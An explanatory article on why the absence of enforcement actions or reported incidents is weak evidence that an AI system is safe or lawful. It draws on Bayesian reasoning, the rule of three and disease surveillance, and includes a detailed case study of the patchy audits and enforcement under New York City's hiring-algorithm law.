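# Reasoning from absent enforcement as evidence of AI system safety

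## How the absence of enforcement or incidents can count as evidence

Reasoning from absent enforcement means inferring that an AI system is safe, lawful or otherwise acceptable because no regulator has acted against it and nobody has reported an incident involving it. Vendors use this reasoning when they assure a hospital or an employer that nobody has ever complained about their product. Officials use it when they find few violations of a new law and conclude that companies obey it, and AI developers use it when they point to the millions of people who have used a model without disaster. Doctors, veterinarians and drug regulators have long faced the same question of what to conclude when no harm appears, and much of the theory comes from them.

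A clean record is a period with no publicly known enforcement action against a system and no publicly known incident involving it. Its value as evidence of safety depends mainly on whether harm would have come to light. A clean record is good evidence if someone would almost certainly have noticed the harm, complained and been taken seriously, but it is almost none if nobody was looking, because a harmful system would then have had the same record as a harmless one.

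### What people conclude from a clean record

People draw several conclusions from a clean record, often without saying which. A system is safe if it causes no more than some tolerated amount of harm, and lawful if it breaks no law that applies to it. It is compliant if its operator has carried out the particular duties a given rule imposes, such as commissioning an audit or posting a notice. The broadest conclusion is that the system is acceptable, meaning that people may go on using it after weighing its benefits and the alternatives as well as its harm and legality.

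An AI system can be lawful without being safe, and vice versa. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice in a country that has no law on medical chatbots, and a hiring tool can treat every applicant fairly while the employer skips a legally required audit. An absence of injuries can therefore be evidence of safety, but it is hardly any evidence that an audit took place. An absence of fines can be evidence of lawfulness, but only under the laws enforced by the agency that could have issued them.

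Even when an agency has investigated a company and taken no action, that is weak evidence that the company acted lawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sometimes sends a company a letter to tell it that an investigation is over. The FTC explains that a decision to close a case can reflect the amount of harm to consumers, the agency's priorities or the best use of its resources. An older FTC page, *Closing Letters*, warns that closing a case does not necessarily mean that anyone found the company innocent, and adds that opening one does not mean the company was guilty. CDIA (2021), a trade association for the consumer data industry, relayed a statement from an FTC blog that staff may close an investigation for practical reasons even when they are concerned that the company broke the law.

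The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, rewrote its dismissal notices. In the old notice, the EEOC told both sides that it could not conclude from its investigation that the information established a violation. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the EEOC now tells them that it makes no determination about what further investigation would establish, and that the dismissal does not certify compliance. A closed investigation is still some evidence of compliance, since staff would probably have pursued a blatant violation if they saw one. That inference is not available when the agency never opened an investigation.

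### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks call the move from "nobody has shown that it is harmful" to "it is harmless" the argument from ignorance, or *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. They usually list it among the fallacies, a charge that dates back to John Locke. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the stock example that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. The paper pairs this with an argument that sounds far more respectable, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects.

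Many philosophers would reject both kinds of evidence. *Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings, 2020) collects their views. Robinson (1971) held that ignorance is a good reason to suspend judgement but no reason to take a side, and Kelley (2014) compared trying to get knowledge from ignorance to turning brass into gold. Cummings also surveyed 879 members of the British public and found the same suspicion. One respondent, asked about a food additive that had been widely used for 40 years and tested many times, answered that this suggested safety but did not prove it. That seems right, and most of the defence of such arguments is that they can give a reason to believe something without proving it.

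Defenders of arguments from ignorance start from cases in which everyone accepts them. Cummings reads a timetable for the train from Belfast to Dublin, sees stops at Dundalk and Drogheda, and tells a friend that the train does not stop at Newry. This inference is sound because the timetable is complete, so it would list a stop at Newry (logicians call this a closed world assumption), and because Cummings has read through the stops. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) worked through many everyday cases in which the inference is reasonable, and others, including the Salem witchcraft trials, in which it is not.

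Not hearing about an event can be evidence that it didn't happen, as the title of Goldberg (2011) suggests: *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. This inference relies on coverage: someone is in a position to find out, that person would pass the news on, and enough time has gone by for it to arrive. Someone who has heard nothing of a coup in a neighbouring country can safely infer that there was none, but can infer nothing about burglaries there, because news of them probably wouldn't reach that person.

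The public record of an AI system is usually closer to the burglary example, because no one commits to recording every harm and often no one has looked for them. But some records are more complete than others, and the more complete the record, the stronger the inference from silence. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a staff picnic. You ask the colleague organising it whether Smith will be there, and the answer is that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This answer is worthless if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, conclusive if everyone has, and in between it should make you more confident the more people have replied. Similarly, "The agency hasn't said that the system is unlawful" is stronger evidence the more systems the agency has examined.

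*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had proposed this view, that the textbook examples are weak arguments but not because of their form. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extended it to other traditional fallacies, such as begging the question. People's ordinary judgements also seem to fit this view. In one of the 2005 experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Ratings differed little between arguments for positive claims (4.53 on average) and negative ones (4.27), but much more between unreliable sources (3.21) and reliable ones (5.58). These ratings show what people find persuasive, but the case that they are right has to come from probability theory.

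Some writers doubt that probability alone determines when missing evidence supports a conclusion. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* describes arguments from ignorance that are cogent even though nobody could say "if it were true, we would know". The presumption of innocence seems to be an example, since a court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, however poor the police work was. A company can similarly claim that it is entitled to be treated as law-abiding until an agency proves a violation. That may be a good rule about who carries the burden of proof, but it gives a buyer or a patient no information about the product. Brewer raises a different objection in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* Geologists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even where they had little hope of finding any, and Brewer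 thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a starting point for investigating related hypotheses. A clean record can also prompt someone to investigate whether a report would have surfaced, but a vendor who presents the record as the result of that investigation has not carried it out.

### How far a clean record should move a belief

The probabilistic defence can be put as a short formula. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that a system which is in fact harmful or unlawful would have produced a visible report or enforcement action by now. Let *f* be the chance that an acceptable system would have drawn one anyway, through a mistaken complaint, for instance. A clean record then has probability 1 − *f* if the system is acceptable and 1 − *d* if it is not, and Bayes' theorem gives:

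posterior odds of acceptable = prior odds × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

The prior odds are the odds one would have given before learning that the record was clean. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a clean record is if the system is acceptable than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that a clean record provides no information about whether the system is acceptable.

With even prior odds and an *f* near zero, the probability that the system is acceptable rises from 50% to 91% if a bad system would have come to light nine times in ten (a ratio of 1/0.1, or 10), but only to 51% if it would have come to light one time in twenty (a ratio of 1/0.95). The table adds two other prior probabilities.

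| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 10.5% | 51% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column shows how a weak clean record can pass for a strong one. Someone who was already 90% sure that a system was safe becomes 90.5% sure on learning that no problems have come to light, if few would have come to light anyway. That person may well cite the clean record as the reason for their confidence, though they had nearly all of it beforehand. A sceptic who started at 10% stays at about 10% after seeing the same record. The two may argue at length about what the record shows when they actually disagree about the prior.

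An enforcement action is also normally stronger evidence than the absence of one. Hahn and colleagues found that, starting from even odds and with a test that does better than chance, positive evidence is stronger than negative evidence whenever false alarms are rarer than misses. This is normally true of enforcement, since agencies seldom punish the innocent and often miss the guilty. Suppose the chance of an action is 0.05 for a bad system (*d*) and 0.001 for a good one (*f*). An action is then 50 times as likely if the system is bad, while the lack of one is only 1.05 times as likely if it is good. It is therefore consistent to take a fine seriously but give little weight to the absence of fines.

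Setting *f* near zero is usually harmless, but it can mislead when careful operators test their systems and publish the faults they find, while careless ones never look for faults. Acceptable systems might then produce more visible reports than bad ones. The ratio is 1 if *f* equals *d*, and it drops below 1 if *f* is larger, in which case a clean record should lower a buyer's confidence.

Veterinary epidemiologists use essentially the same formula when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence. The sensitivity of surveillance is *d*, and its specificity is 1 − *f*. Epidemiologists generally assume that specificity is perfect, because a country with little or no disease follows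 up every positive result until it is confirmed or ruled out. The posterior probability above corresponds to the probability that the country is free of infection, given that surveillance found none.

Before calculating anything, epidemiologists fix a design prevalence, the minimum level the infection would have reached if it were present. People tend to leave this step out when they talk about AI. Sensitivity can't be calculated without it, because surveillance that would catch a disease in a tenth of all herds might easily miss it in one herd out of ten thousand. Likewise, the probability of detecting harm from an AI system can't be calculated until someone specifies how much harm is in question. A tool that wrongly turns away one applicant in five is more likely to cause an uproar than one that wrongly turns away one in five thousand, so the same clean record can be decent evidence against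 the higher error rate but worthless against the lower one.

### The stages between harm and public knowledge

One way to estimate *d* is to break detection into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have happened. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) does this for foot-and-mouth disease among cattle in North Africa, using figures that veterinarians from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia gave as their general impressions at a workshop. The steps are that an infected animal shows visible signs (95%), the farmer notices (95%), the farmer contacts a veterinarian (70%), the veterinarian suspects the disease and sends off a sample (100%), the laboratory tests it (100%), and the test comes out positive (99%). Multiplying these gives an overall detection probability of 62.5%.

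That is a good system, but it has one clear weakness, which is that it depends on the farmer deciding to call. Cameron and colleagues list fear of the consequences and mistrust among the common reasons farmers don't report. Veterinarians also have a conflict of interest, since the farmer who would suffer from the report is their client. An employer that would have to report its own hiring software, or a hospital that would have to report its own diagnostic tool, is in much the same position.

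For an AI system the chain is longer. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the system and report it. The report has to get to a body with the power to do something, and that body has to investigate, act, and make its action public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people notice 30% of harms, trace 30% of those to the system and report 20% of what they trace. Suppose further that a quarter of the reports reach the right body and lead to an investigation, and that half of the investigations end in public action. No single figure looks hopeless. The product is

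0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00225,

or about one harm in 444. Other routes to publicity, such as a newspaper story or a lawsuit, would add to this, but each of them has its own chain and most begin with the same two steps, noticing and tracing.

Because the probabilities are multiplied, doing very well at one stage also cannot make up for doing almost nothing at another. Cameron and colleagues compare the farmers with a weekly survey of poultry for avian influenza. The survey detects infection in a sampled flock 95% of the time, a much higher rate than the farmers achieve with their cattle. But it covers only 100 of 233,770 barns, and because it runs weekly while the target is detection within five days, it catches only about 71% of cases in those barns in time. Its overall chance of detecting a first outbreak on time is 0.029%, compared with 61% for the farmers. Similarly, a rigorous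 audit of a handful of AI systems would barely change the probability of detecting problems in all the others.

### Many chances to be caught

A clean record can still count as evidence of safety when each harm has only a one in 444 chance of detection, because a bad system in wide use will do harm many times. If *n* harms each have an independent chance *q* of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the expression that Cameron and colleagues give for a disease that has spread to *n* herds. With *q* at 1/444, or 0.00225, the chance of at least one detection is about 2% for ten harms, 20% for a hundred and 90% for a thousand.

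Enforcement that misses many cases can still produce a high *d* if exposure is large enough. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, such as applicants screened, patients treated or miles driven. This is the best argument available to the maker of a popular product, and it is a serious one. If the system were hurting people at any appreciable rate, there would be so many victims that at least one case would surely have been detected.

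The calculation assumes that each harm has an independent chance of being detected, with its own chance of an alert victim and a diligent official. Suppose a hiring tool passes 30 of every 100 men on to an interview, but only 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. Ten women in each hundred lose an interview to the bias, but 80 are rejected, and none of them can tell whether she is one of those 10 or one of the 70 whom an unbiased tool would also have rejected. After screening 100,000 women, the tool has harmed 10,000, and the chance that any given victim will notice is still roughly nil. A table of pass rates by sex would expose the bias, but the employer or the vendor holds the figures. The formula assumed 10,000 chances of detection, but there is only one, which is that someone draws up the table. The small number of audits, complaints and penalties under New York City's hiring-algorithm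 law has to be read with this in mind.

Veterinarians face this problem when an infection causes no symptoms. Cameron and colleagues note that farmers' reports are of no value for detecting a disease that animals carry without visible signs, and adding more farmers does not change that.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bad system's harm is the kind individuals can spot, and a 90% chance that it shows only in aggregate figures that nobody compiles. Then *d* cannot exceed 0.1, however many people use the system. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.9, and a clean record can raise an even prior to at most 53%. Beyond a certain point further use adds nothing, so a clean record over a billion uses is no stronger evidence than one over a million.

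Bias is the clearest example, but anything that stops all the reports at the same stage has this effect. The customers may all have signed the same confidentiality clause, or the only agency with jurisdiction may have stopped opening cases. So before giving weight to a large number of users, one has to ask whether a single cause could have silenced them all.

### The rule of three

Exposure can also be turned into a limit on how often harm occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking two things whenever a study announces that no serious adverse effects were seen: how thorough were the methods for detecting them, and how many patients did the study follow, for how long? Statisticians have a handy rule for the number of patients. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, then 3/*n* is an upper 95% confidence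 bound on its rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set the rule out in 1983 in an article entitled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

If each use causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, a run of *n* harmless uses would happen less than one time in twenty.

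*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. It would take 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's level.

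Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remind fellow surgeons of the rule of three when enthusiasts for keyhole surgery were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule also applies to an example Cummings gives of a sound argument from ignorance, in which 10,000 people take a new cholesterol drug in a trial and a panel of experts, finding no evidence of harm, concludes that the drug does not cause harm. The rule supports only the weaker conclusion that any given harm affects fewer than about 3 people in 10,000. A reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the trial, yet it would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug.

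The bound is easily mistaken for an estimate, and it is a poor one. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor might reasonably have believed beforehand that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and 95% likely to be less than five times as risky. Combining those beliefs with the 167 clean patients gives an expected risk of 0.022%, some eighty times lower than the rule-of-three figure. Using the bound can also lead to understating a risk. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of disease. Using the expected rate, which drew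 on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gives 5%.

All of this assumes that an event which happens gets counted. Under-reporting, harm or malfunction that occurs but never reaches the body meant to record it, breaks that assumption. If only a share *r* of events is reported, then *n* uses without a report are equivalent to *n* × *r* uses under full observation, and the bound becomes 3/(*n*·*r*). For a system with a million uses and no reported harm:

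- with *r* = 1, the bound is 3 harms per million uses;
- with *r* = 0.01, it is 3 per 10,000, so that the million clean uses are compatible with some 300 actual injuries;
- with *r* = 0.00225, the product of the illustrative chain above, it is about 1,300 per million.

We can't estimate the reporting rate *r* from a clean record, because zero reports are consistent with any rate from 0 to 1. The figure has to come from another source, as it does for medical devices, where much of the harm goes unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that under regulatory guidance, companies should not estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports. Instead, they should apply the rule of three to the patients they studied, whose number *n* they know and whom they monitored for harm. *Computing limits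 on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* shows that we can sometimes put an upper limit on risk without knowing *r*. The share of all reports on a drug that mention a given reaction is an upper limit on the risk of that reaction, as long as people report it at least as readily as other problems and the total number of adverse episodes among the drug's users does not exceed the number of users. This method can help with a drug that has thousands of reports, but not with a system that has none, because there is no share to calculate.

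Independence matters here as much as it did for the chance of being caught. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which varnish had caused no recorded harm to young children, many of whom had received it several times. A child who tolerates the varnish once will probably tolerate it again, so repeat applications are weaker evidence of safety than applications to new children. How much weaker depends on the correlation between one application and the next. That correlation cannot be estimated when no harm has been recorded, so the researchers calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If a thousand people have used an AI system a million times in total, and no harm has been reported though any harm would have been, the same calculation gives a bound of 3 in a million for a correlation of 0 and 3 in a thousand for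 a correlation of 1.

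## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: few audits, few complaints, few penalties

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It makes employers publish a tool's pass rates by sex and race, which would expose a biased tool. If the law worked as its sponsors hoped, anyone could look up how a tool treats different groups, and a clean record would be good evidence that the tool is fair.

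Under New York City's hiring-algorithm law, few employers have published audits, few people have complained and the city has imposed few penalties, if any. We would expect the same record whether most employers obeyed the law or many broke it and nobody was in a position to catch them. New York is a useful case because students, researchers and state auditors have tested several of the steps needed to discover a violation.

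### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to make hiring or promotion decisions, or to substantially assist the people who make them. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

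The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The rate is the share of the group that the tool passes on to the next stage or, if the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the share that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

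That is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use to spot hiring practices that may discriminate. They generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem that warrants a closer look. The tool imagined earlier, which passed 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women, has a ratio of 0.67 and would fail. However, the ratio alone does not prove or rule out illegal discrimination.

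Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 and keeps using the tool has fully complied with the law, even if it is breaking federal law. Perfect compliance would therefore not make the tools fair, though it would let other people see whether they were.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which licenses businesses and enforces local rules on pay, schedules and consumer fraud, also enforces this law. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, a year of violation at the top rate costs $547,500. The law gives job seekers no right to sue, so only the agency can enforce it against employers.

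### The employer decides whether the law applies

Much depends on whether software "substantially assists" a decision. Under the agency's rules, it does if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and the CV 20%, the law does not apply, because the interview counts for as much as the score. If the employer shifts one percentage point from the interview to the score, the law applies. Nobody outside the company can tell these two arrangements apart, and people inside it may struggle to, since few managers weigh candidates to the nearest percentage point.

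Two employers can therefore lease the same tool from the same vendor, and only one may need an audit. The law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it doesn't need one. It also places no duty on the vendor, who knows most about the tool, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists during the law's first six months and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

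### Missing audits

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits on the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers. Wright and colleagues had trained them to search as a determined applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results represent professional jobs better than warehouse or shop jobs.

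The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants through their search and some follow-up emails to employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5%.

It is tempting to conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues explain why this does not follow by listing seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

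- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has commissioned an audit and keeps the results off its website to limit its legal risk.
- It has commissioned an audit and sends applicants the notice by email or post.
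- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Four kinds of employer look the same to someone checking their websites. An employer with no hiring tool is obeying the law, and one that emails its notices may be too. An employer that keeps using a covered tool while it waits for an auditor is breaking the law, because the audit has to come first. An employer that has declared itself exempt may be right or wrong.

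Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge null compliance. An employer that has posted no disclosure is either complying or not, but outsiders cannot treat the missing disclosure as a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applies. If 5 employers in 100 post an audit, anywhere from none to all of the other 95 could be violating the law.

Null compliance also makes it easier for a violator to keep a clean record. A duty to publish normally helps to catch people who ignore it. If a restaurant has to display a hygiene certificate and doesn't, anyone passing by can see the violation. But nobody can tell from a careers page whether an employer uses software to rank applicants, so the duty to publish adds very little to the chance of detecting a violation.

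The employers' own explanations help a little. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them, two sent audits that the students had not found, and one said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The 23 may all have been telling the truth, but an employer that knew it was breaking the law is unlikely to have written back to say so, and the great majority of employers did not reply.

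The two extra audits also show how easy the documents were to miss. In failed searches, the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average. Some employers put the information in a page footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among their privacy notices. In several statements that looked like the required notice, companies announced that they did *not* use such tools, or did not rely on them alone (which is not enough to escape the law). Even a published audit does not settle whether the law applies, since one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

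A longer search found more audits, but still few for large companies. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% (about ten) of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They compared this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software, which often relies on automated systems or AI to process applications.

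Legitimate exemptions alone can't easily explain the gap between 2% and 98%, but the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. Some applicant tracking software only stores and sorts applications, and some ranks people but the employer gives the ranking no more weight than an interview. Some of these companies also may not use the software for jobs in New York.

Even published audits may not stay online for long. The agency keeps no public collection of them, and Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors posting each year's audit at the same web address, replacing the previous one. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Anyone who wants to know in 2026 what an employer published in 2023 may have to rely on an archived copy, if one exists.

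### What the published audits leave out

The audits that employers published look reassuring. Some employers had posted the same report from the same vendor, which left Wright and colleagues with 13 different reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8.

The nine low ratios were about 2% of the 386, but they might all have come from one report or from nine of the 13. A typical report contained about 30 ratios, because it covered each sex, each racial or ethnic group and many combinations of these, sometimes with several sets of ratios. A tool that treats one group badly has a problem even if its other 29 ratios are fine, so the share of tools with a problem can't be read from the 2% figure.

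A larger worry is that employers choose which audits to publish. Audit providers interviewed by Wright and colleagues for *Auditing Work* said that, in their experience, many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These are recollections, and the providers gain if employers believe that tools need auditing. Still, they have little reason to invent stories about their own clients breaking the law.

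One employer posted an audit in 2023 and took it down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

An employer with bad audit results would have a financial reason to keep them private. Publishing them gives a rejected applicant's lawyer or a federal agency numbers to build a case on, and a discrimination case can cost far more than $547,500. Not publishing them risks a fine, but from an agency that cannot easily tell that the audit exists. Never commissioning an audit may be safer still, because an employer that has not measured its impact ratios cannot be made to hand them over. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance and note that researchers have documented it in environmental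 policy and public health.

Selective publication can make the published audits look good even if many tools do badly. Suppose that half of all audited tools have a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group, and that employers publish every good audit but only one in 40 bad ones. For every 100 tools, the public would see 50 good audits and one or two bad ones, so about 98% of the published audits would be good. We don't know the real rates of failure or publication, so we can't tell from the nine low ratios whether few tools fall below 0.8 or employers withhold most of the bad audits.

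Missing data can also hide bias in audits that employers do publish. Applicants often do not give their sex or race, so auditors cannot assign them to a group. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools appearing to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often be violating it once these applicants are taken into account.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a comfortable ratio of 0.9. The auditor left out another 60 applicants who did not state their sex, of whom the tool advanced 15. If all 60 were women, the tool advanced 60 of 160 women, or 37.5%, and the true ratio is 0.75. That is an extreme case, and the truth is probably milder, but the published 0.9 does not rule it out. Readers can't judge the risk without knowing how many applicants the auditor left out.

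The agency's rules let auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is reasonable because ratios based on a few people are unstable. Wright and colleagues found that the reports omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The published audits would therefore contain no evidence of bias against these applicants even if the tools treated them badly.

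### Few complaints

The DCWP has enforced Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told a City Council committee that the agency had "not received a significant number" of complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In the next sentence, she promised to "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" by educating businesses first. A council member could easily have taken the shortage of complaints as a sign that this culture already existed.

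Before complaining, an applicant has to learn that software played a part in the decision, know that the law requires an audit, look for the audit and fail to find it, suspect that the employer is covered, and work out which agency to tell. Applicants normally learn about the software from a notice that the law requires the employer to send. If an employer skips both the notice and the audit, its applicants are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about, so the worst violators may well receive the fewest complaints.

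Applicants who do suspect a problem have little evidence. Sam Levine (2026), Mayuga's successor, wrote about personalised prices and wages in *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*: "The company sees everyone while each of us sees only ourselves." Rejected applicants are in the same position. They also have less reason to complain than a worker who is owed wages, because a successful complaint may get the employer fined but won't get the applicant the job.

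In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. To test the complaint process, the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and called 311, the city's general helpline. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), operators misrouted 75% of the test calls about hiring tools, which never reached the DCWP.

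In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary for the consulting firm DCI, Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. City staff did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The online instructions were unclear, and the agency had never tried to find out why complaints were so rare.

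A 75% failure rate is damning, but it only partly explains why there were so few complaints. If three in four calls never reach the agency, five complaints received would mean about 20 made, which is still very few over two years in a city with millions of workers. If each call has an independent one in four chance of getting through, ten callers have a 94% chance of getting at least one complaint to the agency. Hundreds of complaints would probably have left some trace, even in poor records.

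Most of the missing complaints, then, were probably never made, which limits how much fixing the city's helpline would help. Clearer instructions and better-trained operators help people who already know they have a complaint, but not applicants who never learned that software was involved.

### One problem or seventeen

The agency also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, taking the names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. It found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors then reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential instances, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

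This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how well the agency detects violations. As a rough illustration, suppose the agency has a 1 in 17 chance of noticing a problem when an audit it reviews has one, and never objects to a sound audit. If an employer's audit passes review, the likelihood ratio in favor of the audit being sound is 1/(1 − 1/17), or about 1.06. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the audit was sound would raise that to 51.5%.

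The figure depends on the count of 17, which are potential issues the Comptroller's auditors identified, not proven violations. Some companies may also account for several of them, in which case the chance of catching a bad company at least once would be higher than the chance of catching a given problem. Suppose the agency was right to dismiss most of them, and only four were real, including the one it found. The detection probability would then rise to 1 in 4 and the likelihood ratio to 1.33. That would raise the starting probability from 50% to only 57%, so passing the review would still be weak evidence.

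Even a detection rate of 1 in 17 is too high for most employers, because the agency reviewed only 32 companies, all of which had published an audit. They were presumably among the more conscientious employers in the city. The review left out employers that published nothing, so it could not have caught them.

The agency's methods explain some of the difference. According to DLA Piper, the agency's staff did not use their own formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations, though they could have done both. Mayuga had told the Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. Checking whether an auditor calculated an impact ratio from suitable data takes some knowledge of both.

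### The agency's reply

In its response to the Comptroller, the DCWP said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, cross-training for staff, proper tracking of complaints, more help from the technology office, and closer review of bias audits, including whether employers renew them each year.

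Timko and Schmidt report that the agency declined to research why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's auditors had identified, though it might look into some of them.

The agency could be right about non-compliance. If the definition is as narrow as Groves and colleagues say, perhaps few employers need an audit, and 23 of the 26 replies to Consumer Reports fit that view. But a tool the law doesn't cover can be just as biased as one it does, so if most tools aren't covered, a clean record under the law is not evidence that most tools are unbiased.

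The agency also lacked evidence for its belief. It had received few complaints, but through a system that had lost most of the test calls, and its review had found one problem where other auditors found 17. Both results would have looked much the same if violations were common. The agency declined to research the shortage of complaints, which could have shown how strong that evidence was.

Its point about resources is fairer. Mayuga testified that the previous mayor's administration had given the agency a novel law outside its usual field and no new resources. An agency with limited staff has good reason to focus on cases where people are visibly losing money. In 2025 the DCWP recovered a record $44.4 million for more than 24,000 workers, according to its March 2026 budget testimony (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Most of that came from a $38.9 million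 settlement with Starbucks under a law on work schedules.

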